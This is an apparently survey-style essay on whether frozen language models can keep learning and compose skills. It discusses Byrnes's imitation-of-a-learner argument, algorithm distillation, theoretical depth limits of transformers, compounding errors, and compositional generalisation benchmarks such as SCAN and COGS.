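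This shows that the training objective has no maximum at human level, but it leaves open whether training will find the extra skill. Yudkowsky says that a GPT model obviously won't factor products of large primes. It also leaves open what the model does when it acts. A predictor good enough to foresee a chess player's blunders will play those blunders if someone asks it to continue that player's game. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who can play a character less intelligent than she is. On this comparison, the predictor can play better than the player it imitates, but someone who wants good chess still has to get it to stop imitating that player.

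Several readers objected that Yudkowsky's title is about trained models, while his argument is only about their training task. They also disliked his claim that this task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks that no human does perfectly, such as predicting what their eyes will see next. In the discussion, Yudkowsky accepted the narrower reading, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. This answers the argument that models are limited by the abilities of the people who wrote their training text. It doesn't answer Silver and Sutton's point about missing information, because prediction loss can be computed only on text that somebody has written.

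### Imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument in March 2026. He accepts that a predictor can copy what people know and do today, but denies that it can copy how they continue to learn. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned Atari games by estimating the value of each action and adjusting its weights after seeing the results. Each can start with almost no skill, build on what it has learned, and work out things that nothing in its surroundings demonstrates.

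Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict every move of a deep Q-network that is itself learning the game Breakout over a million steps. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the moves it predicts. Would it keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played far better than anything it had seen its teacher do? Byrnes says no, for reasons that come to this:

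1. After training, the imitator's weights are fixed, so anything it learns later has to be held in its activations, the temporary numbers the network computes from its context.
2. The teacher's later play depends on millions of weight updates, each of which builds on the ones before.
3. The only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out.

He adds that a system that does carry them out is running the teacher's learning algorithm and is no longer doing imitation learning.

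Byrnes doesn't think the obstacle is imitation as such, and he makes this clear with a comparison to Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction, impossible to run on a real computer, which considers every computable program that might have produced the data. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and the weights then shift towards programs that predict well. The deep Q-network, with its update rule, is one of these programs. That guarantees

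$$\text{total log-loss} \;\le\; \text{log-loss of the true program} + \ell \ln 2 .$$

If the program is 100,000 bits long, the extra loss is at most about 69,000, or less than 0.01 per move over ten million moves. Such a predictor includes the learner itself among its hypotheses and would keep improving as the learner does. Training a transformer searches a far smaller space, the functions a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers. More data brings the transformer closer to the best function in that space, but that function may approximate poorly a learner that changes over millions of steps.

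Byrnes does not claim that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying category theory, and that activations can reproduce a small number of weight updates. He also accepts that a system that kept retraining its weights on its own output would be a continual learner, though he doubts that it would invent useful new concepts. In the discussion, he extended his argument to RL, which he thinks cannot teach a frozen model to learn continually either.

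The first two premises describe the set-up, so the dispute is about the third, which is too strong as a general rule because some learning algorithms have shortcuts. A gambler who updates an estimate after each of a thousand pulls of a slot machine ends up knowing only how many pulls there were and how many paid out, which anyone can find by counting. An imitator also doesn't need the teacher's exact updates if a procedure that takes less computation improves its play as much. Whether such a procedure exists for learning a new science is an empirical question, and Byrnes has proposed a test of it.

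### The linear-algebra test

Suppose someone trains a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then puts linear algebra textbooks in the model's context without changing its weights. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further?

Byrnes predicts that it can't. The concepts of linear algebra are explained in terms of one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A student learns the subject over weeks of study that change her brain, and her notes make sense to her later because of that change. If she could send the notes back to herself before the course, she would still need the weeks of study. The model doesn't change in this way, so Byrnes thinks it has to make sense of the whole subject again, in a single pass, for each new token.

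Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it. He pointed to indirect evidence: AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, some researchers report that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is very new, and models struggle with unusual private code. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the explanation that models use long contexts unreliably and that more data helps almost any method.

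The test would be valuable because it specifies in advance what counts as new. One critic pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to show that a transformer couldn't do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, including navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this isn't learning for a model that has read perhaps two billion lines of code, because a person who had read that much could do the job by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but almost any success could be explained this way, including the mathematical results of frontier models.

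A failure would still need careful interpretation, because removing linear algebra also removes much of physics, statistics and computer science, which might leave the model worse at mathematics in general. A good control would train a second copy on the same textbooks. If the trained copy could then extend the subject and the copy with only the books in context couldn't, the result would support Byrnes. If both failed, the result would provide little evidence about the difference between learning in weights and learning in context.

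### Notes, cached activations and long episodes

Most of the replies to Byrnes concern how much a frozen model can do between reading the textbook and answering. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps one pass can perform. When the model writes a token and reads it back, the first layer can use the result of the whole stack. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million sequential steps. Silver and Sutton similarly describe a language model that adds tokens to its own context as a universal computer, able to execute any algorithm.

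Byrnes agrees that a model could in principle emulate any computer this way, but thinks this is irrelevant to understanding. He argues that notes are just more text, so a model that can't make sense of the textbook in one pass can't make sense of the textbook plus notes either, and will struggle to write useful notes in the first place. His critics answer that textbooks are written for humans, and that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several of them, and notice which ones help. Byrnes thinks no text of any kind could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. He offers an intuition for this claim but no proof.

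Critics also point to the cache, where a transformer stores activations for every token at every layer for later tokens to use. When the model predicts the next token, stored activations and weights are both fixed numbers that help determine the output, so a concept worked out once could stay available without any change to the weights. But information in the cache never moves to lower layers. If the model works something out at layer 7 while reading token 12, layer 4 can't use it at token 72. Each new concept that depends on an earlier one must then be computed at a higher layer, and eventually there are no layers left. The information can return to the lower layers only through a token the model writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

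Some evidence suggests that caches can support learning on a small scale. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) trained a transformer to learn in context on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The model stored intermediate computations in its memory of earlier tokens and retrieved them to choose actions, and its method matched neither of the standard textbook types of RL. So frozen weights can support a learning procedure that nobody specified. But Byrnes is concerned with learning that requires many new concepts that build on one another, and finding a way through a maze doesn't require this.

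The reply about training is the hardest to judge. In a long episode, an agent that learns from its early steps will do better on later ones, so RL should favour weights that make the agent learn as it goes. One could also let an agent write notes after one task and reward it for success on the next. LaMer, a method that applies RL across repeated episodes, already trains for something similar. The critic who made this point conceded that current models are bad at such learning and that RL is an inefficient way to produce it. Byrnes answers that the weights are still frozen in use, whatever method set them. But he does not estimate how much an agent can learn before frozen weights become a limit, and a few weeks' worth of learning might be enough for a great deal of useful work.

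Some systems avoid the problem by moving what they learn into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes several ways to do this, such as training a model without a document in its context to match the predictions it made with the document. The essay adds that continual learning may not be necessary for a given goal, since a model can produce new insights in a field even if it would learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician would.

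### Did the model learn to learn?

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the most direct attempt to imitate a learner, algorithm distillation, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran an RL algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete learning history, from unskilled early attempts to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer on these histories by behaviour cloning, but had it predict each action from a history of observations, actions and rewards that covers several episodes. Because the recorded agent improves from one episode to the next, the model can predict its actions accurately only by learning how it improves.

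In the Dark Room task, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. In a harder version, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and it has to find a new goal using only information from its own attempts. Laskin and colleagues found that it improved from episode to episode and needed less experience than the algorithm that had produced its training data. A model trained in the same way on expert play alone did not learn to adapt.

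*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. All the Dark Room tasks share the same room and differ only in where the goal is. The agent can wander until its context contains a successful episode, then go back to the rewarded square. No square is more than eight steps from the centre, so one success is enough for near-perfect play. Choosing one goal out of 81 takes about 6.3 bits of information, which is very little to learn about a new task. The same rule explains why expert recordings didn't work, since the expert always succeeds and the recordings never show what to do after a failure. According to the post, this view would change if an agent trained in the Dark Room could learn a very different task in its context, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

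This also weakens the efficiency result, because the original algorithm started each task from scratch, whereas the transformer had already encountered the room many times. In a comment on a later paper of the same kind, Byrnes gives the example of a video game. If a friend needs 20 tries to beat a boss and you then do it in two, you have learned how to beat that boss, but there's no reason to think you have learned how to learn. He suggests ending the recordings well before the teacher has finished improving, because a student that had learned the learning algorithm should keep improving beyond the last performance in the recordings.

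An experiment with a ten-armed slot machine is better evidence for Laskin and colleagues. The odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in testing. The model still adapted, so it had learned to respond to rewards rather than just to prefer odd arms. Good even arms were rare in training but not absent, so the test differs from training less than it first appears to. This evidence suggests that the model learned a way of learning that works for one family of tasks, which is more than a fixed habit but less than a general learning algorithm.

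### Learning within the context window

Later work on algorithm distillation has mostly reduced the computing resources it needs or tried to compensate for its dependence on the teacher. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, compress long histories into a fixed number of memory tokens and match the final performance of the standard method with much smaller context windows. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of its input. Byrnes objected, based on its learning curves, that the student never did better than the teacher it could see in its context.

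*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) accepts part of this criticism, noting that earlier methods tend to copy the teacher's inefficient behaviour. It proposes that the transformer also learn, in context, to predict the result of each action and then plan with those predictions. An inefficient teacher's records can still show accurately how the environment responds, so the predictions need not repeat the teacher's bad choices. This gives the agent a way to do better than its teacher, although it does so by adding a planning procedure to the imitation.

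*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing Byrnes's point about sequence. It describes transformers trained to imitate three algorithms whose internal calculations the experimenters could compute exactly, which let them check the model's updates as well as its actions. One was a Bayesian method for choosing informative questions. Another was UCB, which plays slot machines by favouring arms that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. The last was Q-learning in its simplest form, which keeps a table of values and changes one entry after each step:

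$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next situation, $\alpha$ the size of the update and $\gamma$ the weight given to future reward. All three imitators came much closer to their teachers than untrained transformers did, though that is a weak test. When the experimenters ran them for longer than in training, the Q-learning imitator worsened more than the other two.

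That pattern roughly fits Byrnes's argument. UCB needs only the number of pulls and payouts for each arm, and a transformer can add those up in any order. Each Q-learning update uses values that earlier updates produced, so the order matters and there may be no shortcut. But the experiment used small models on small tasks, and it shows only that imitation gets less accurate over longer runs, not that it ever becomes impossible.

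*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether a large language model can learn new knowledge from its context and apply it. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, with an average of nearly 17 separate checks per task. GPT-5.1 did best in the original evaluation in February 2026, solving 23.7% of the tasks, though newer models may do better. This score is hard to interpret as evidence about new concepts, because a model can fail a task by overlooking a detail in a long document it otherwise understands. Still, solving nearly a quarter of the tasks suggests that frozen models can use some unfamiliar knowledge. To test whether they can learn unfamiliar concepts that build on one another, researchers would have to control what the model learned before it read the material, as in the linear-algebra test.

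## Theory: why composition is hard for transformers

The fixed stack of layers that limits what a frozen model can learn from a textbook also limits much simpler reasoning. A language model may recall who someone's mother is and where that woman was born, yet fail when a question needs both facts at once. There are three possible explanations: no setting of the model's weights gives the right answer, a suitable setting exists but training doesn't find it, or training would find it if the examples were more varied. The claim that transformers "can't compose" may mean any of these, and each has a different remedy.

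### One pass through a transformer

A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text. In each layer, attention updates the vector at position $i$ with a weighted average of what it reads at that position and earlier ones:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} r_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top Q^\top K x_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(x_i^\top Q^\top K x_k)}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. A layer runs $H$ of these units, called heads, in parallel. Each head outputs $d$ numbers with a precision of $p$ bits. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer does the same with different weights.

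The proofs use two features of transformers. Each attention head compresses all its input into $d$ numbers, however long the text is. Each layer computes its attention weights from the vectors it receives, so information retrieved in a layer can't affect where that same layer attends.

### What one layer cannot compute

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists the mothers of $n$ people, then the professions of $n$ women, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer such questions reliably if $n$ is large enough.

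The proof involves three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace sends "Helen". Faye doesn't know which woman matters, so she has to describe her whole list. With $n$ women and $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and telling them apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If the message were shorter, at least two different lists would produce the same message. Those lists differ for at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

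An attention layer would let Faye send less. The sums in the formula split into a part from her sentences, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. For each head, Faye needs to send only her share of the average ($d$ numbers) and her share of the total weight (one number), which comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits altogether. If the layer always answered correctly, the three could use it to beat the limit. So it must fail on some prompts whenever

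$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

For a layer with 12 heads of 64 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, the left side of the inequality is 12,480 bits, so the inequality holds for about 1,220 people or more. With 10,000 people and random lists, the layer gets at least 30% of questions wrong.

The difficulty is that the layer weighs the sentences about professions using the vector for "John", before Helen's name has reached that position. A second layer can use "Helen" to find "Helen is a doctor". Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies even to a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token, which doesn't contain Einstein's name.

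*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar proof for one-layer state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, so the limit isn't unique to attention. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism intended to avoid such limits, although Peng and colleagues warn that a model to which a proof technique doesn't apply won't necessarily perform better.

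### More layers and written steps

Real models have dozens of layers, so the one-layer result has little direct bearing on them. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends it to any fixed number of layers. The paper's task chains $L$ functions, each of which takes the previous result and a further piece of the query. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use, so the positions that hold a function can't read the functions applied before it. The model's width has to grow as a power of the prompt's length if it has $L$ layers, but only as a power of the logarithm of that length if it has $L+1$. A single layer is also enough if the model writes out $L$ intermediate results.

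This proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that an extra layer or written steps can make a hard task easy. But the theorem gives no useful threshold for a real model, because it applies only when $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the prompt length. For two layers of the size above, the prompt would need more than $10^{1000}$ tokens for the theorem to apply.

Writing out intermediate steps helps, but a shallow model still needs many of them. Peng and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer must write at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ steps to solve a long enough chain of compositions.

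Peng and colleagues also prove a limit for deeper models, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computer memory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do its calculation in memory proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the conjecture is true, no such model can decide in one pass, for every large enough input, whether some chain of legal moves leads from a start to a goal. An agent faces this kind of question whenever it plans. They call such results "mere warnings" because the limits apply only above some unknown size. The limits also apply only to a single pass, and earlier proofs, which Chen, Peng and Wu cite, show that writing out enough steps removes them.

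### Where the second fact is stored

In those proofs, the facts are in the prompt. Having to recall facts from weights adds another obstacle, even for a model with plenty of layers. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses the question "the birthplace of the mother of a". If a's mother is b and b was born in c, the model has to answer c in one pass without writing b.

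Suppose a model with eight layers learned from separate sentences that the mother of a is b and that b was born in c, and stores both facts in layers 1 to 4. When asked where the mother of a was born, the model has b only after layer 4. Layers 5 to 8 have their own weights and cannot look up the birthplace in the earlier layers. The model therefore needs a second copy of the birthplace in these later layers, and a third step would need a third copy.

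Some setting of the weights contains all those copies, so the model can represent the answer. But training on sentences that state one fact does little to push the model towards storing a second copy, because the lower layers already predict those sentences correctly. A two-step training question that passes through b does push it towards storing one. This explains why, in an earlier experiment that Zhang and Chen discuss, transformers failed on two-step questions whose middle person had never been the middle person in training. More varied data can therefore fix the missing copies in a standard transformer, but the data would have to cover each person separately.

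Writing b out avoids the problem, because b then re-enters the model as an input token at layer 1. Training on written steps may also move the first step to an earlier layer. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) could read the middle entity at layer 3 in a model trained this way, compared with layer 5 in a model trained only on answers. This left the first model more layers for the second step.

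Another remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use the facts stored for the first. Zhang and Chen found that this wasn't enough on its own. They suggest that the second pass received b as a hidden vector, which differed from the token input needed to retrieve the stored fact. Converting the first pass's result back into a token's input vector helped some of their models when those models were trained only on answers.

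Next-token prediction creates a further difficulty. In a sentence such as "a's mother's birthplace is c", the token after "a's mother's" is "birthplace", so training pushes the model to predict a relation just when it would be useful to work out b, the mother, whom the sentence never names. Even the design that avoided this conflict gained accuracy and then lost some of it under next-token training. These models were small and trained on an artificial world of 1,000 entities, whereas the ordinary text used to train a large model may already include many examples with well-known people as the middle step.

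### Small errors over many steps

An agent that writes out every step avoids the shortage of layers, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error is about 0.004%. To finish half of all 100-step tasks without an error, it needs to get about 99.3% of steps right. Peng and colleagues suggest that such cascades of errors are one cause of language models' false statements.

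The calculation assumes that accuracy per step is the same for tasks of any length, but Foster and colleagues' result on log-loss implies that training on enough clean, long recordings can raise it.

Mistakes are often not independent either, because they cluster in hard problems. Suppose an agent never errs on half its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of the tasks, rather than the 37% expected if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

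Most importantly, the calculation treats every error as fatal. Suppose the agent checks each step, repairs a share $r$ of its errors and wrongly changes a share $f$ of its correct steps. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ then becomes

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon(1-r) + (1-\varepsilon)f.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0$, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the agent completes 90% of the tasks. But if it also spoils 1% of its correct steps, it completes only 33%, which is worse than not checking. Self-correction therefore works best when something outside the model shows that a step went wrong, such as a program that crashes or a door that stays shut. The agent also has to correct the mistake before it becomes irreversible, for example before the only key breaks.

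### How many combinations training must include

The number of possible combinations grows so fast that no training set can contain them all. With four languages, for example, there are about a million ways to translate a word ten times in a row. In general, if a task has $T$ steps with $D$ options at each, there are $D^T$ possible tasks. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that seeing about $D \ln(100DT)$ of these tasks, chosen at random, can be enough for a learner to do the rest.

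The main idea is that the learner needs to see every part, but not every combination. A random task uses a given option at a given step with probability $1/D$. After $m$ tasks, the chance that this option has never appeared at this step is at most $e^{-m/D}$. There are $DT$ pairs of option and step, so the chance that any is missing is at most

$$DT\,e^{-m/D},$$

which is 1% when $m = D\ln(100DT)$. For the translation chains, the formula gives 34 tasks out of a million.

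The theorem describes an idealised learner that has unlimited examples of each training task, can tell the options apart, and sees the result of every step. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers on translation chains and found that the models needed a few hundred tasks, and that this number rose in proportion to the length of the chain rather than its logarithm. They suggest accumulating errors as a possible reason.

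The main test used parity. The model has to work out whether a secret set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If it writes a running result after each secret position, it has 15 options per step for a 15-bit string. Transformers trained with running results on about 122 secret sets of seven positions were right more than 95% of the time on the more than 6,000 sets they hadn't seen. Without the running results, each secret set is a separate option in a one-step task, so the theorem gives no reduction in the number of sets needed for training. In a smaller version of the task, transformers trained without running results did little better than chance.

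Training on many tasks doesn't help if a part is missing from all of them. In a version with ten bits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every set containing both 4 and 6 from training, and the model still scored 96.2% on those sets. When they removed only the sets with 5 in second place, it scored 45.6% on them, about chance, although 5 still appeared in first and third place. The model had to learn "5 in second place" as a separate part. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) turn this into a measure of how far the training and test data differ in where each function appears and which functions follow it. They also warn that an unseen sequence of functions may be less new than it looks. For instance, if one function leaves its input unchanged, the sequence may do exactly what a shorter one in training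 did.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees demonstrations of each new task, which show which parts to combine. An agent looking for a new strategy has to work that out for itself, and even demonstrations may not be enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, showed language models examples of two skills separately and of both together. The models often applied just one skill to a question that needed both, and adding more single-skill examples generally made them perform worse.

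### Which unseen cases the data support

Training on final answers alone requires far more data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines which unseen cases a learner can then infer by substitution. Its coverage principle treats two pieces of input as equivalent if they have given the same output in at least $k$ shared contexts and never different outputs in the same context. An unseen case is covered if the learner can reach it from a training example by swapping equivalent pieces.

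Suppose a model has seen these answers, and no training example names any of the mothers.

| | Birthplace | Profession | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother | Lima | doctor | unseen |
| Ben's mother | Lima | doctor | Oxford |
| Carl's mother | Lima | unseen | unseen |
| Dora's mother | Cairo | unseen | unseen |

"Ana's mother" and "Ben's mother" agree in two contexts, so with $k=2$ the model can swap them and infer that Ana's mother went to Oxford. "Carl's mother" agrees with them in only one context. That is enough if $k=1$, but the inference is risky because many women come from Lima. Nothing in the table can be swapped for "Dora's mother", so her profession and university lie outside the coverage for any $k$.

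Chang and colleagues prove that covering every combination of known parts in a two-step task with $n$ symbols takes about $n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$ random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 symbols and $k=2$, that is roughly 5.6 million out of a billion possible inputs. In their experiments, the amount of data transformers needed grew with $n$ at a rate that fitted the theory and hardly changed as the models became about 20 times larger, so a bigger model doesn't remove the need for more varied data. Writing out the intermediate result reduced that need, as in the parity task.

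Substitution works less well when the second step directly uses a part of the input that the first step also used, because two inputs can then produce the same intermediate result but need different final answers. The model has to learn which inputs are equivalent separately for each value of the shared part. Chang and colleagues found that having the model write out its intermediate steps only partly solved this problem, and they suggest the problem may be one reason language models struggle with planning.

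Coverage limits only what a transformer can do by substitution. The experiments used random lookup tables, which have no general rule to discover. In ordinary tasks, a model might learn that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, or reuse the relation "mother of" to find a grandmother. Either would let it answer questions outside the coverage.

### Longer inputs than in training

Length generalisation also requires finding a general rule. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict when transformers will find one. They wrote solutions to simple tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can transform every position at once or combine information from earlier positions, but it can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number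 of layers.

They conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those in its training data if its task meets three conditions, which match the three explanations for failure. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. It must be possible to write that solution as a RASP-L program, which they use as a test of whether training will find it. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths.

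Counting from one number to another meets all three conditions. The program finds the two endpoints, looks at the last number written, and either adds one or stops. These steps don't depend on the sequence's length. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 100. If every training sequence had contained exactly 50 numbers, stopping after the fiftieth would have fitted the data just as well. Parity and addition have no simple RASP-L program in their usual form, and models trained on them failed at greater lengths. The models did much better when Zhou and colleagues changed the format and the written steps so that a simple program existed.

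Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture precise and proved a version of it. Their idealised learner chooses nearly the simplest transformer that answers correctly on all inputs up to half the maximum length. They prove that, for a large class of tasks, this transformer will also be correct up to the full length if the maximum length is large enough. The tasks in this class use information about position only in local or repeating ways. The theorem doesn't specify how large the maximum length must be. Its measure of simplicity also penalises attention between distant positions, which standard training penalises at most indirectly.

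*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large transformer starts with a chaotic mixture of many computations and may not find the right one. It also suggests that some ordinary transformers could learn parity, which has no short RASP-L program, by ignoring position and averaging all the bits in the first layer. That would count against using RASP-L to decide what transformers can learn, but it wouldn't refute the conjecture about longer inputs. The proof by Huang and colleagues can't settle the disagreement over whether ordinary training finds a simple solution, because it assumes a learner that does.

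## Experiments: models trained from scratch on composition tasks

The cleanest experiments on whether ordinary training finds a general rule start with an untrained model, because the experimenter then knows exactly which combinations its training data left out. If the model fails on a withheld combination, the experimenter can change one property of the data or the model and train again.

### Words and phrases in new places

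In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Look opposite left twice", for example, means turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look. In one test, the verb "jump" appeared in training only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in longer commands of every kind. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but the networks of 2018 got almost none of the longer commands with "jump" right.

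COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, requires a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some of its tests put a known word in a new role. For example, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, then as an object in the test. Other tests put a known kind of phrase in a new role. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but in the test they modify subjects ("The pizza in the oven burned"). Transformers scored close to 100% on many of the word tests and 0% on this phrase test.

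In a 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni instead trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages in which the same words kept changing their meaning, so the model had to work out each meaning from a few examples in its context. Trained this way, the model got nearly all of the "jump" commands and COGS word tests right, but it still failed the COGS phrase tests completely.

Results like these led many researchers to conclude that transformers handle new structures less well than new words. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) attributes this difference to the data rather than to transformers themselves. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name ("Alice"), a simple phrase ("a cat") and a phrase with a preposition ("a cat on a mat"). Hundreds of nouns that behave alike give a model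 good evidence that another noun will do the same, but three kinds of phrase are much weaker evidence that whatever can be an object can also be a subject. Patel and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that adding more verbs to SCAN was enough for ordinary transformers to handle "jump" almost perfectly.

Moisio and colleagues tested the idea by adding new kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training data. They never added the withheld case, a subject with a prepositional phrase. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

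| Training data | Accuracy on the withheld case |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone" as subject | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase as object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

Extra sentences of the original kinds made no difference, as accuracy was 2.1% without them. New verb tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, gave a small gain that was less than half the usual spread between training runs. In an earlier test with the original COGS format, phrases like "eating a bone" raised accuracy to 32% when they appeared in both subjects and objects, but only to 0.2% when they appeared in subjects alone. The model seems to need examples of one kind of phrase in both roles before it treats subjects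 and objects as accepting the same phrases.

The withheld case may be less new than it seems, because "a man painting the spaceship" and the artificial phrases have the same word order as "a man on the spaceship". Progress was also slower on SLOG, a set of harder structural tests, where more variety and a simpler output format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Adding the new noun phrases raised accuracy on subjects with relative clauses from zero to only 1.8%.

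Moisio and colleagues used SCAN to compare words with structures more fairly. They built 120 training sets of nearly equal size, varying the number of verbs, of ways to build a verb phrase, and of ways to arrange whole commands. Accuracy on a withheld item rose from about 0–3% with little variety of the relevant kind to 60–90% with a lot, at which point new structures were no harder than new words. Adding variety of another kind could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% when 90 extra kinds of verb phrase were also added, probably because each verb then appeared in fewer examples.

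### Sequences that only look new

Test accuracy can also make a model look better at composition than it is. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply chains of functions to six-letter strings. The six functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most frequent letter. Some models wrote out the string after every function, while others, which they call direct models, gave only the final string. The test used chains that were missing from training.

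Direct models did well on many of these chains. But when Pruthi and colleagues replaced the six functions with random lookup tables, direct models scored 0% on chains of every length from two to six, while models that wrote out each step remained nearly perfect.

This happens because different chains of ordinary functions often do the same thing. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. A model that has learned one chain can therefore answer for the other without combining the functions. Chains of random tables are almost never equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues then divided the chains of ordinary functions so that no test chain had an equivalent in training. Direct models scored 4%, compared with 70% when every test chain had an equivalent in training.

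These figures depend on what counts as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues counted two chains as equivalent if they gave the same output for just 1% of inputs. When they instead required agreement on 50% of inputs, accuracy on chains without an equivalent in training was 28%, and at 95% it was 84%. So the direct models could handle chains with no exact counterpart in training, but they usually needed a training chain that gave the same answer for a large share of inputs. An agent's success on a "new" series of actions is likewise weaker evidence of generalisation if a familiar series would have led to the same result.

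Models that wrote out the steps did well on unseen chains of the training length, but much worse on considerably shorter or longer ones. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to functions appearing in positions where the models had rarely or never seen them.

### More data and larger models

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got ordinary networks to compose by training them on more tasks and giving them more neurons. They used feedforward networks, which are the simplest kind of neural network and a component of every transformer. Each task combined a few modules, such as three out of 16. Each module was a table of weights, and the chosen tables were added together to produce the weights of a small network. The model received an input and a description of the task, and had to give the same output as that small network.

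Models trained on enough combinations of modules did almost perfectly on the withheld ones. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Results were similar whether the task description named the modules in words, scrambled their codes or only gave examples, although some descriptions required a larger model. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where the modules were preferences and the network had to learn the best actions for each combination.

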